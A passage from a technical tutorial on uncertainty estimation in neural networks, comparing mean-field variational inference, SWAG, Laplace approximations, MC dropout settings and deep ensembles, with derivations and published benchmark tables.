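The theorem no longer applies to networks with two hidden layers. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded, closed region. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units. The first outputs the desired mean (up to a constant that the output bias restores), and its output weight is almost exactly 1. The second outputs the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the second unit's output by its weight therefore gives a random term with the desired variance, which can have a hump anywhere in the region.

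Fitting does not always find the good approximations that the family contains. In the same two-cluster problem, Foong, Burt and colleagues divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the fitted network's at 300 points on the line joining the clusters. The mean-field networks were often over-confident by a factor of ten in the gap and somewhat under-confident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When training started from a network that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximizing the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The failure is therefore at least partly due to the objective, because the optimizer started from a good solution. In the active-learning task, four hidden layers reduced the error to 0.31, but random selection did about as well, at 0.32.

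Farquhar and colleagues argue the opposite, that deep networks do not need correlated weight distributions because depth itself creates the correlations. In a network without nonlinearities, the layers multiply together into one matrix. If one entry of that matrix is a·b and another is a·c, the shared factor a makes them correlated even when a, b and c are independent, provided neither b nor c has mean zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three or more weight layers, every pair of entries can have non-zero covariance. The proof does not show that such a network can produce every possible covariance, and their extension to nonlinear networks holds only within a region where the network acts linearly.

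They also proved that, under mild conditions, a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the exact predictive distribution for regression, not only its mean and variance. They note that the network may have to be extremely wide and its weight variances tiny. Either could produce a very low ELBO, so variational inference might never select that solution.

Their HMC experiment provides more direct evidence. They took samples from one peak of the posterior and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with a full covariance and one with independent weights. They repeated this in networks of different depths but about the same number of weights. The Gaussian with independent weights fit much worse than the full-covariance one in shallow networks, but only slightly worse in deep ones, so at least some peaks of a deep network's posterior are close to mean-field. They deliberately examined one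 peak at a time, so the results don't cover what happens between peaks.

### SWAG and the evidence from large networks

HMC is infeasible for large image classifiers, so Farquhar and colleagues used SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). SWAG continues training a trained network by stochastic gradient descent and collects snapshots of the weights. The average of these snapshots is the mean of a Gaussian, and their scatter determines its covariance. The usual version stores a variance for every weight plus a small number of recent deviations from the mean, which capture some of the correlations between weights. A diagonal version stores only the variances. With 20 stored deviations, SWAG needs about as much memory as 22 networks, and prediction requires one forward pass per sampled set of weights.

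The spread of this Gaussian comes from the noise in training, so it depends on settings such as the learning rate, and it covers only the region through which the training path passed. Still, the two versions allow a comparison with and without correlations. Farquhar and colleagues compiled these published results on ImageNet:

| Network | Covariance | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
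| DenseNet-161 | Diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | With correlations | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | Diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | With correlations | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

They call the diagonal version marginally worse on NLL and ECE. That is fair for accuracy and NLL but harder to accept for calibration, as including the correlations cut the ECE by half or more on both networks. Fitting a temperature to each version might remove this difference, but the table does not include temperature-scaled results. In another pair of methods from the same compilation, the mean-field method was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 on ResNet-18 compared with 0.080 for the method with structured covariance. Those two methods also used different training algorithms, so the covariance alone does not explain the difference.

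Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Foong, Burt and colleagues less than it seems, because they tested different settings. Farquhar and colleagues mostly scored large classifiers on test images from the same source as the training images, few of which fall in gaps between the training data. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested inside such gaps, on regression problems small enough to have a trustworthy reference. A deep mean-field network can do well on an ordinary test set and still be over-confident where data are missing. There is good reason to avoid mean-field networks for low-dimensional regression, where new inputs often lie between old ones, but much less evidence against using them for large classifiers.

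### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Ordinary training with weight decay finds a peak of the posterior, ŵ. Near a peak, the log posterior looks like an upside-down bowl:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(ŵ | D) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at ŵ. Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where minus the log posterior curves sharply, because small changes in the weights damage the fit, and large in directions where it curves gently.

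The true Hessian of a network need not give a valid covariance, so practitioners usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives. For regression with noise variance σ² it is

H ≈ (1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + Λ

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and Λ is the inverse of the prior covariance. Building it takes one backward pass per training example, but inverting it costs time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. A common shortcut treats the layers as independent and writes each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.

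Predicting by drawing weights from this Gaussian often goes badly wrong. In the workshop paper on in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues left this version out of a figure because its error bars would have filled the whole plot. The remedy was to replace the network with its straight-line approximation around ŵ:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

The prediction then stays at f(x; ŵ), with variance g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x) before observation noise, and no sampling is necessary. The second approximation repairs the first because some weights can change without changing the predictions.

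A large network has many such directions. A toy example is the network f(x) = w₁w₂x, trained to w₁ = w₂ = 1. Raising w₁ by t and lowering w₂ by t leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the data contribute no curvature to the Gauss–Newton matrix in this direction, and the Laplace Gaussian is as wide there as the prior. But the output is actually (1 + t)(1 − t)x = (1 − t²)x, which is zero at t = 1 and −3x at t = 2. The weights that preserve the prediction lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, while the Gaussian spreads along the tangent to that curve at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Samples far along the tangent therefore underfit the training data. The linearized network's output does not change with t, so the same samples still fit the data when they are used in that network.

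A recent design, the kernel-projected posterior, builds the whole Gaussian from these directions. Stack the gradients g(xₙ) for all training examples as the rows of a matrix J, and let P be the projection onto the space they span. With a prior of the same variance α⁻¹ for every weight, the covariance is

Σ = α⁻¹ (I − P)

The variance is zero in every direction that changes a training prediction of the linearized network, and equals the prior variance in every direction that doesn't. Sampled networks, once linearized, therefore agree on all the training inputs and can differ anywhere else. This Gaussian is the exact posterior of the linearized network if the labels contain no noise, which is an extreme assumption for most real data. It keeps the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian drops without having to store them, because an algorithm can draw a sample by taking random weights and projecting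 out the directions that change predictions on each batch of data in turn. This saves memory but takes many passes through the data. Without linearization, the samples would still leave the curve, unless the method recomputed the directions as it moved.

The linearized Laplace approximation handles gaps in regression training data well. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted several standard datasets by one input feature at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the datasets, the ordinary network and the mean-field network failed catastrophically. Only the linearized Laplace approximation did well on ordinary random test sets and also avoided catastrophic failure on all the gaps. The networks were small, with 50 units per hidden layer, and the Laplace versions used smooth tanh units because ReLUs had caused problems with linearization.

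For classification, or without linearization, prediction usually still requires averaging over sampled weights. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard et al., 2026) avoids this in regression by skipping the weight posterior. The method adds the model's own prediction to the training data as if it were a new observation, then computes how much the likelihood, the prior term and the curvature change. A large change means the prediction is uncertain. Across the paper's regression tasks, this gave better-calibrated predictions than the classical Laplace approximation.

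### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

The form of the Laplace approximation that needs the least computation keeps every layer fixed except the last. For ResNet-18 on ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights excluding biases, few enough to store a full covariance. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that approximating the posterior over only the last layer is enough to limit one kind of overconfidence.

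A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number δ, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the logit grows linearly with δ. For almost every input, confidence then approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because the logit still grows without limit after being divided by the constant T.

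Now let the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let φ be the features that the earlier layers produce. With two classes, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

As the features grow, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, so z levels off. In the limit of large δ,

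|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction. The sign of z is the same as that of μᵀφ, so the predicted class never changes and accuracy stays the same.

The guarantee is stronger when λ_min is larger. If ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ_min = 4, confidence far from the data can't exceed 83%. If λ_min is instead 0.01, the bound is so close to 100% that it is useless. A wider prior lowers the bound but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance using both ordinary validation images and random noise.

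The theorem covers two classes, but the experiments used ten or more. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000, a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced its average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. In the same test on a handwritten-digit network, confidence remained at 99.9% with last-layer Laplace, while a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all layers reduced it to 55.6%. Most systems do not encounter such extreme noise. On photographs of house numbers, last-layer Laplace lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from CIFAR-10 images rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

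It is very fast, though. Fitting took 23 seconds on CIFAR-10. Predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the Kronecker-factored version, because only the last layer has to be recomputed for each sample.

Last-layer methods can also represent the higher uncertainty in gaps between training data, provided they keep the correlations between weights. In their two-cluster problem, Foong, Li and colleagues fixed the first layer and gave the output weights a full-covariance Gaussian. The uncertainty rose between the clusters, as it should, but it did not when the output weights were independent. Neither version can represent uncertainty about the features, so if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar object to the same features as a familiar one, the model assigns both objects the same probabilities.

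### The families side by side

Last-layer Laplace is the natural first method to try on a network that is already trained. For small regression problems with gaps in the data, it is worth using linearized Laplace over all the weights, or HMC if time allows. SWAG suits networks that can be trained for a while longer, and mean-field inference suits large networks that will be trained from scratch. The Gaussian approximations here are limited to a single peak, but ensembles and mixtures of Gaussians can cover several.

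In the table, d is the number of weights, S is the number of weight settings drawn for prediction, and R is the number of deviations that SWAG stores.

| Family | What varies | Memory | Prediction time | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Every weight, independently | 2d | S passes | Cannot make weights compensate for one another; often over-confident in gaps |
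| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | Every weight, with correlations inside each layer | d plus two small matrices per layer | S passes, or one pass plus gradients if linearized | Underfits when sampled without linearization |
| Laplace, last layer only | The last layer's weights | d plus the last layer's covariance | About one pass | No doubt about the features; guarantee only far from the data |
| SWAG | Every weight, as it moved during late training | About (R + 2)d | S passes | Covers one region; spread depends on training settings |
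| Kernel-projected Gaussian | Every weight, in directions that preserve the linearized training predictions | d per sample, plus access to the training data | S linearized passes, after slow sampling | Assumes noise-free labels and relies on linearization |
| HMC | Every weight, with no fixed shape | S × d | S passes | Extremely slow to run; may miss separate peaks |

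## Setting the dropout rate, placement and number of passes

MC dropout is popular because it needs no extra network and hardly any new code. If a network was trained with dropout, the user can leave dropout on when predicting, run the same input through several times and average the results. The user still has to choose the rate at which units switch off, the layers where they do so, and the number of passes. The rate matters most because it largely determines how much the passes differ, and ordinary training never adjusts it.

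### Many weight settings from one trained network

In each pass, every unit in a dropout layer is off with probability p, the dropout rate. Switching a unit off has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If M is the trained weight matrix, one pass therefore uses

W = M · diag(z), where each zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p

A layer of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, or about a million billion. The approximate posterior consists of that many separate points, and p fixes the probability of each. Training can only move the points together, by changing M.

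Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training already fits this distribution by variational inference. They replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian. A unit's outgoing weights then come from a Gaussian around their trained values with probability 1 − p, and from a Gaussian around zero with probability p. The aim is to maximize the ELBO, which has a fit term and a penalty for straying from the prior. One random pattern per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the fit term, and ordinary dropout training computes exactly that. With many hidden units and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/l², the penalty is approximately (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, plus terms that do not depend on M. Dividing by the number of training examples, N, gives the loss for a classifier:

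Loss = (1/N) Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, Wₙ) + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p) l² / (2N)

This is dropout training with weight decay λ. For regression with half the squared error as the loss, λ is also multiplied by the noise variance.

The derivation ties the weight decay to the dropout rate and the amount of data, but practitioners often ignore this. If someone uses p = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 on every classification task, these settings imply a prior standard deviation of 2.1 for each weight with 1,000 training examples, but 0.21 with 100,000. The prior becomes ten times narrower even though no one chose to change it. The derivation also assumes dropout before every weight layer, while many networks have it only near the output, and it treats p as given. Ordinary training leaves out the terms that depend only on p because they have no effect on M, so nothing in the loss fits the dropout rate to the data.

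Another technical problem is that the penalty becomes infinite as the narrow Gaussians shrink to points. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by giving the Gaussians a width too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. Foong and colleagues note that the resulting objective is not strictly an ELBO.

In early tests on ten regression datasets, MC dropout had a better log-likelihood than an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation. However, Gal and Ghahramani also chose the noise variance by its log-likelihood on validation data, and the dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005. On the Boston housing data, the log-likelihood was −2.46 with dropout, −2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero, and −2.57 with probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout helped there, but a well-chosen noise variance alone nearly matched probabilistic backpropagation.

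### How the rate sets the spread

Most software divides the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − p, which keeps the average signal the same. Take a linear output on top of a dropout layer, with activations hᵢ, output weights wᵢ and a bias b:

f = b + Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ zᵢ / (1 − p)

Each zᵢ has variance p(1 − p). Dividing zᵢ by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). The units switch off independently, so their variances add:

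Var[f] = p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (wᵢ hᵢ)²

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) use the same formula to replace the random switches with Gaussian noise. If the sum is 4 and the weights stay fixed, the standard deviation changes with the dropout rate as follows.

| Dropout rate p | p/(1 − p) | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
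| 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.00 |

A network trained at p = 0.5 would not have the same weights as one trained at 0.1, so in practice the difference is usually smaller. Under dropout, the expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus Var[f]. Training therefore has a reason to reduce the spread, which it can do by sharing the work among more units. If n units contribute equally and the bias is zero, the standard deviation is

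|f| · √( p / ((1 − p) n) )

At p = 0.5, if all units contribute equally, the standard deviation of the output across dropout passes is 10% of the mean output with 100 units and 5% with 400. A wider layer therefore makes the model look more certain, even when it is trained on the same data.

The standard deviation is also proportional to the output. Doubling every activation doubles both the prediction (apart from the bias) and the spread. A model of house prices would therefore tend to give a spread ten times as wide for a house worth ten times as much, even if it had trained on many expensive houses. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, saw this pattern in a small nonlinear network trained on noise-free curves. The band around the prediction was wide where the curve was high and narrow where it was near zero, although the data were equally good everywhere.

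### Why the spread cannot peak in a gap

The variance formula also limits where the uncertainty can be high. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a sum of squared activations with positive weights, as in the mean-field formula with a fixed first layer. It is therefore convex in the input, so at any point between two inputs it can't exceed the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

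Foong and colleagues proved this alongside their theorem on mean-field networks, and the limit for dropout is stricter. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, a mean-field network can reach 0.14 on the segments that the theorem covers, but MC dropout can't exceed 0.1 anywhere between the clusters. They also trained a 50-unit dropout network directly to reproduce a variance curve with a hump in the middle, but its variance came out almost constant. Changing the dropout rate p can't help, since the proof holds for every p.

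In principle, dropout networks with two hidden layers do not have this limit, and neither do mean-field networks. For dropout, this holds at any rate between 0 and 1, provided the inputs are not dropped. But normal training did not find solutions that avoid the limit here either, and the deeper dropout networks were still often over-confident by a factor of ten between clusters.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found much the same on a different problem. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the input range, from −0.5 to 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC. The uncertainty of both comparison models grew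 in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's uncertainty band had roughly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, they trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500. The dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the data, although its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

The settings were tuned once and then kept fixed, so the experiment does not test how well a rate chosen separately for each dataset would do. However, a different rate would mostly widen or narrow the whole band, and the problem was the band's shape. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts did produce a band that widened in the gap, because the networks' predictions differed more where there was no training data.

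MC dropout, like mean-field networks, performed poorly in Foong and colleagues' active-learning experiment on naval propulsion data. The table gives the test errors after 50 added examples.

| Hidden layers | Examples chosen by uncertainty | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process got 0.04 or 0.05 by choosing its own examples. MC dropout kept choosing examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall as labels were added. This fault is separate from the missing hump, and critics had noticed it much earlier.

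### The objection that the spread ignores the data

In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband argued that at a fixed dropout rate the spread does not shrink as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki corrected an error in Osband's calculation of the optimal weights, but his conclusion still held.

The example is as small as possible. A network adds up K weights, each of which dropout switches off with probability p, and has to predict a constant from N noisy observations with average ȳ. In this version the surviving weights are not rescaled. If all the weights settle at the same value w, the expected squared distance from ȳ is

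w²Kp(1 − p) + (wK(1 − p) − ȳ)²

where the first term is the variance and the second is the squared error of the average output. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = ȳ / (K(1 − p) + p), and the variance of the output is then

Var[f] = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

Neither N nor the noise in the observations appears in it. To check the result, Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks with K = 500 on 3,200 observations with a mean of 10. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a standard Bayesian answer, the noise variance divided by N, which assumes a flat prior and known noise.

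| Dropout rate | Noise standard deviation | Variance by the formula | Measured variance | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The Bayesian variance rises by a factor of 100 with the noisier data, while the measured dropout variance barely changes. With ten times as many observations, the Bayesian variance would fall to a tenth, but the variance given by the formula would not change. Reducing the weight decay as N grows, as the variational argument requires, doesn't help in this example, because less decay lets the weights grow towards the optimal value above, which slightly increases the spread.

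A larger network can deviate from the formula, but not in a useful way. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network with several layers on a noisy constant and found no spread in its outputs. Dropout does not affect the last layer's bias, so training had set the weights to zero and the bias to the constant. When they removed the bias, the spread returned and grew with the dropout rate.

 

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for this behaviour. It treats each on-off switch as part of the model, with a prior probability of being on. A Bayesian method would update that probability from the data, but MC dropout fits a single value for each weight and then draws the switches from their prior, so the data never influence the switches.

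Their experiment used a model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout on ten weights gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, and none of them matched the true weights, so the true model had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian. Any finite set of points, including a deep ensemble, would also give an infinite divergence, so the positions of the points are a better argument against dropout as an approximate posterior. The points are the trained weight vector and copies of it with some entries set to zero, and there is no reason why plausible alternative models should lie there.

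### Tuning or learning the rate

The usual reply is that the rate can be adjusted. In the example with 500 weights, a rate of about 0.0016 would reproduce the Bayesian variance for the cleaner data, and a rate of about 0.135 would reproduce it for the noisier data. With ten times as many observations, the matching rates would be about 0.00016 and 0.015. A suitable rate exists in each case, but a practitioner may not be able to find it.

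The simplest method is to train at several rates and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data. But held-out NLL scores the total uncertainty, which is often mostly noise. For the cleaner data, a rate of 0.2 makes the epistemic variance more than 100 times too large, yet it worsens the NLL by only about 0.0006 nats if the noise variance is known. That difference is too small for any realistic validation set to detect. Held-out NLL is therefore a poor check on epistemic uncertainty, though it works well for choosing a rate for prediction on familiar data.

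Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, used automatic search to choose settings such as the dropout rate and the number of hidden units. On a toy problem with two rings of points, the search and an entropy penalty added to the loss together cut the ECE from 7.2% to 3.4%. The penalty alone brought it down to 5.4%, so the dropout rate does not explain the whole improvement.

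Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, learn the rate during training instead. They agree that a fixed rate is a defect, since the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. Their remedy is to restore a term that ordinary dropout training leaves out. For a layer with K inputs, the penalty becomes

(1/N) · [ (1 − p) l²/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(p) ], with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

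H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. Fitting the data usually lowers the rate. The term is scaled by 1/N, so its pull weakens as the dataset grows, and in the limit the rate should fall to zero.

Gradient descent can't adjust the probability of a switch that is only ever on or off, so they use a soft switch, drawn from the Concrete distribution:

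s = sigmoid( [ log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. The value of s is usually close to 0 (on) or 1 (off), and it is close to 1 with probability about p. Because s changes smoothly with p, training can adjust p along with the weights.

The learned rates fall as the amount of data grows, but slowly. Gal and colleagues fitted networks with three layers of 1,024 units to a straight line with noise. The rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, so the factor p/(1 − p) fell from about 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67. The same increase in data would reduce the variance of an ordinary line fit about a thousandfold. The network's epistemic uncertainty also fell, but rates this far from zero show how strongly a wide network keeps them high. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first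 two layers reached zero with enough data, while those in the later layers changed little.

Learned dropout rates gave a better log-likelihood than hand-tuned ones on four of nine regression datasets and a worse one on the other five, although one of those five was nearly a tie. The noise variance often mattered more. On the energy dataset, refitting it at the end of training raised the log-likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84, compared with −1.48 for hand-tuned dropout. In a street-scene labelling task, learned rates improved calibration and raised the overlap score from 67.2 to 67.4. The main practical benefit there was saving time, since one training run replaced a search that could take weeks.

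Learning the dropout rate therefore partly answers Osband's objection. It lets the overall level of uncertainty respond to the data, which is necessary in a system that keeps collecting data. However, the variance of a network with one hidden layer is still convex, and Gal and colleagues did not test whether deeper networks with learned rates become less certain in gaps between training data.

### Which layers to drop

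Dropout on the inputs is risky when there are only a few of them. Suppose a network has one input and replaces it with zero in 10% of passes. If the network outputs 0 for one input value and 10 for another when nothing is dropped, the standard deviations of its output at those two values must add up to at least 3 (ignoring rescaling), because the output in the dropped passes can't be close to both 0 and 10. Foong and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for networks of any depth. The learned rates are consistent with this risk, since they fell to essentially zero at the input layer on all the regression datasets.

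Placing dropout just before a linear output is very fast, because the earlier layers need to run only once, but it ties the spread of the predictions directly to the size of the output. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely, since nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this link.

Convolutional networks need a different kind of dropout. Neighbouring positions in an image carry similar information, so when dropout switches off one unit, the units around it pass on nearly the same signal. The passes then hardly differ. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, explain why this matters with an identity for squared error:

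error of the average = average error of the passes − average disagreement

where disagreement is the squared distance of each pass from the average. If the passes stay equally accurate, more disagreement means a better average. Structured dropout increases disagreement by removing larger pieces: square patches, whole channels or whole layers. A network can lose a whole layer only if it has skip connections that carry the signal past it.

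Zhang and colleagues compared these options using 30 passes and rates chosen by validation NLL. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

| Method | Rate | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 74.6% | 1.42 | 15.7% |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.20 | 74.7% | 1.15 | 9.3% |
| Patches | 0.15 | 75.4% | 1.02 | 5.5% |
| Channels | 0.15 | 75.4% | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Layers | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.98 | 3.1% |
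| Deep ensemble of 5 | – | 78.4% | 0.91 | 5.0% |

Dropping channels or layers gave a lower ECE than the ensemble, which had the best accuracy and NLL. The methods were compared without fitting a temperature to each, so some of the differences in ECE might be easy to remove. The advantage of structured dropout depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.35 had an NLL of 0.131, almost the same as channel dropout's 0.128. In an active-learning test on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points with ordinary dropout and by 25.7 with channel dropout as the training set grew from 2,000 to 10,000 images.

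### How many passes

Averaging S passes leaves a sampling error equal to the standard deviation between passes divided by √S. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes, the average has an error of about 0.063 after 10 passes, 0.037 after 30 and 0.020 after 100. The standard deviation is harder to estimate. For roughly Gaussian outputs, its relative error is about 24% with 10 passes, 13% with 30 and 7% with 100.

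Papers therefore differ in how many passes they use. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Laves and colleagues used 25. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, predictions from a single random pass were badly calibrated with every kind of dropout they tried. ECE fell sharply as they added passes, though much less for ordinary dropout than for the structured kinds.

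About 30 passes is a sensible starting point for estimating class probabilities, but 100 or more is better if a decision depends on the spread across passes. A plot of held-out NLL against the number of passes will show where extra passes stop helping. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel if there is enough memory.

### Rescaling afterwards

A fitted temperature can correct much of the remaining miscalibration. Laves and colleagues trained networks at a fixed dropout rate of 0.2, then fitted a single temperature on 5,000 held-out images. They divided the logits of every pass by this temperature before averaging the probabilities. The calibration error, a version of ECE averaged over the classes, fell from 4.5% to 2.0% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and from 32.4% to 12.9% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. A more flexible correction, a small extra neural network, overfitted the held-out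 CIFAR-100 images and raised the DenseNet's error to 48.9%.

They also report cases in which temperature scaling made results worse. On house numbers, it lowered the ResNet's ECE from 2.4% to 1.5% but raised a second score from 2.1% to 3.5%. That score measures how far the error rate is from the entropy of the prediction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ECE is the better guide here, because the error rate and the rescaled entropy would differ even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. If such a classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should be wrong 10% of the time, but its rescaled entropy is 0.47.

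Rescaling can't correct how uncertainty varies across inputs. It applies the same temperature to every input, so it can't raise uncertainty only in gaps in the training data.

### Signs of a badly set rate

Most of these checks need only held-out data and a few extra training runs. Some of the signs indicate a fault that changing the dropout rate will not fix.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
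|---|---|---|
| The passes are nearly identical, and averaging them barely improves the NLL | The rate is too low, or neighbouring units carry the same signal | A higher rate; in a convolutional network, channel or layer dropout |
| Accuracy falls clearly below that of the same network without dropout | The rate is too high | A lower rate, even if ECE gets slightly worse |
| The best rate is at the edge of the range searched | The search was too narrow | A wider range |
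| The spread stays the same after training on much more data | The rate is fixed | A new search at the larger data size, or a learned rate |
| The spread follows the size of the prediction but not the size of the error | Dropout sits just before a linear output | Dropout in the inner layers only |
| The spread is close to zero everywhere in a regression | The bias may be carrying the prediction | A check of the last layer's weights |
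| The spread does not rise when a middle range of inputs is held out of training | The approximate posterior has the wrong shape | Another method, such as linearized Laplace or an ensemble |

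## Building an ensemble

MC dropout gets all its networks by switching off parts of a single set of trained weights, while a deep ensemble trains several complete sets. The ensemble takes more computing time, but its networks can differ from each other much more than those from dropout.

### The standard recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The method has four steps.

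1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule. For a classifier this is the usual NLL. For regression the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the loss for one example is ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).
2. Make K copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is K = 5.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each.
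4. Average the predicted probabilities, giving every member the same weight.

In regression, the ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with variance 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 is the aleatoric part and the 4 comes from the members' disagreement. Some practitioners train on squared error and use only the disagreement as the variance. In a toy regression, this gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variance.

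The original recipe also trained each member on inputs shifted by 1% of their range in the direction that raises the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called this step optional. On images of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added members.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compared ensembles with published MC dropout results on ten regression datasets. On the energy dataset, the ensemble had a lower NLL than dropout (1.38 compared with 1.99) but a larger root-mean-square error (2.09 compared with 1.66). Part of the gain in NLL may come from the noise model rather than from ensembling, because the ensemble learned a separate noise variance for each input, while the dropout networks used one value for all inputs.

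As an approximate posterior, a deep ensemble is K equal point masses:

q(w) = (1/K) · [ δ(w − w₁) + … + δ(w − w_K) ]

Here δ(w − w_k) puts all its probability on the weights of member k. Each member trained with weight decay is at or near a peak of the posterior. The ensemble can therefore cover several peaks, but it does not represent their widths.

### Why random starts give different functions

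The loss of a neural network has many separate low regions, called basins. Training moves downhill from the initial weights, so different random initial weights usually lead to different basins. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) says that members of a deep ensemble reliably reach different basins. It also cites evidence that the basin is settled early: if a network is copied after a certain point in training and the copies continue with differently ordered data, they stay connected by a straight path of low loss. Ensemble members that share their early training are therefore likely to end up in the same basin.

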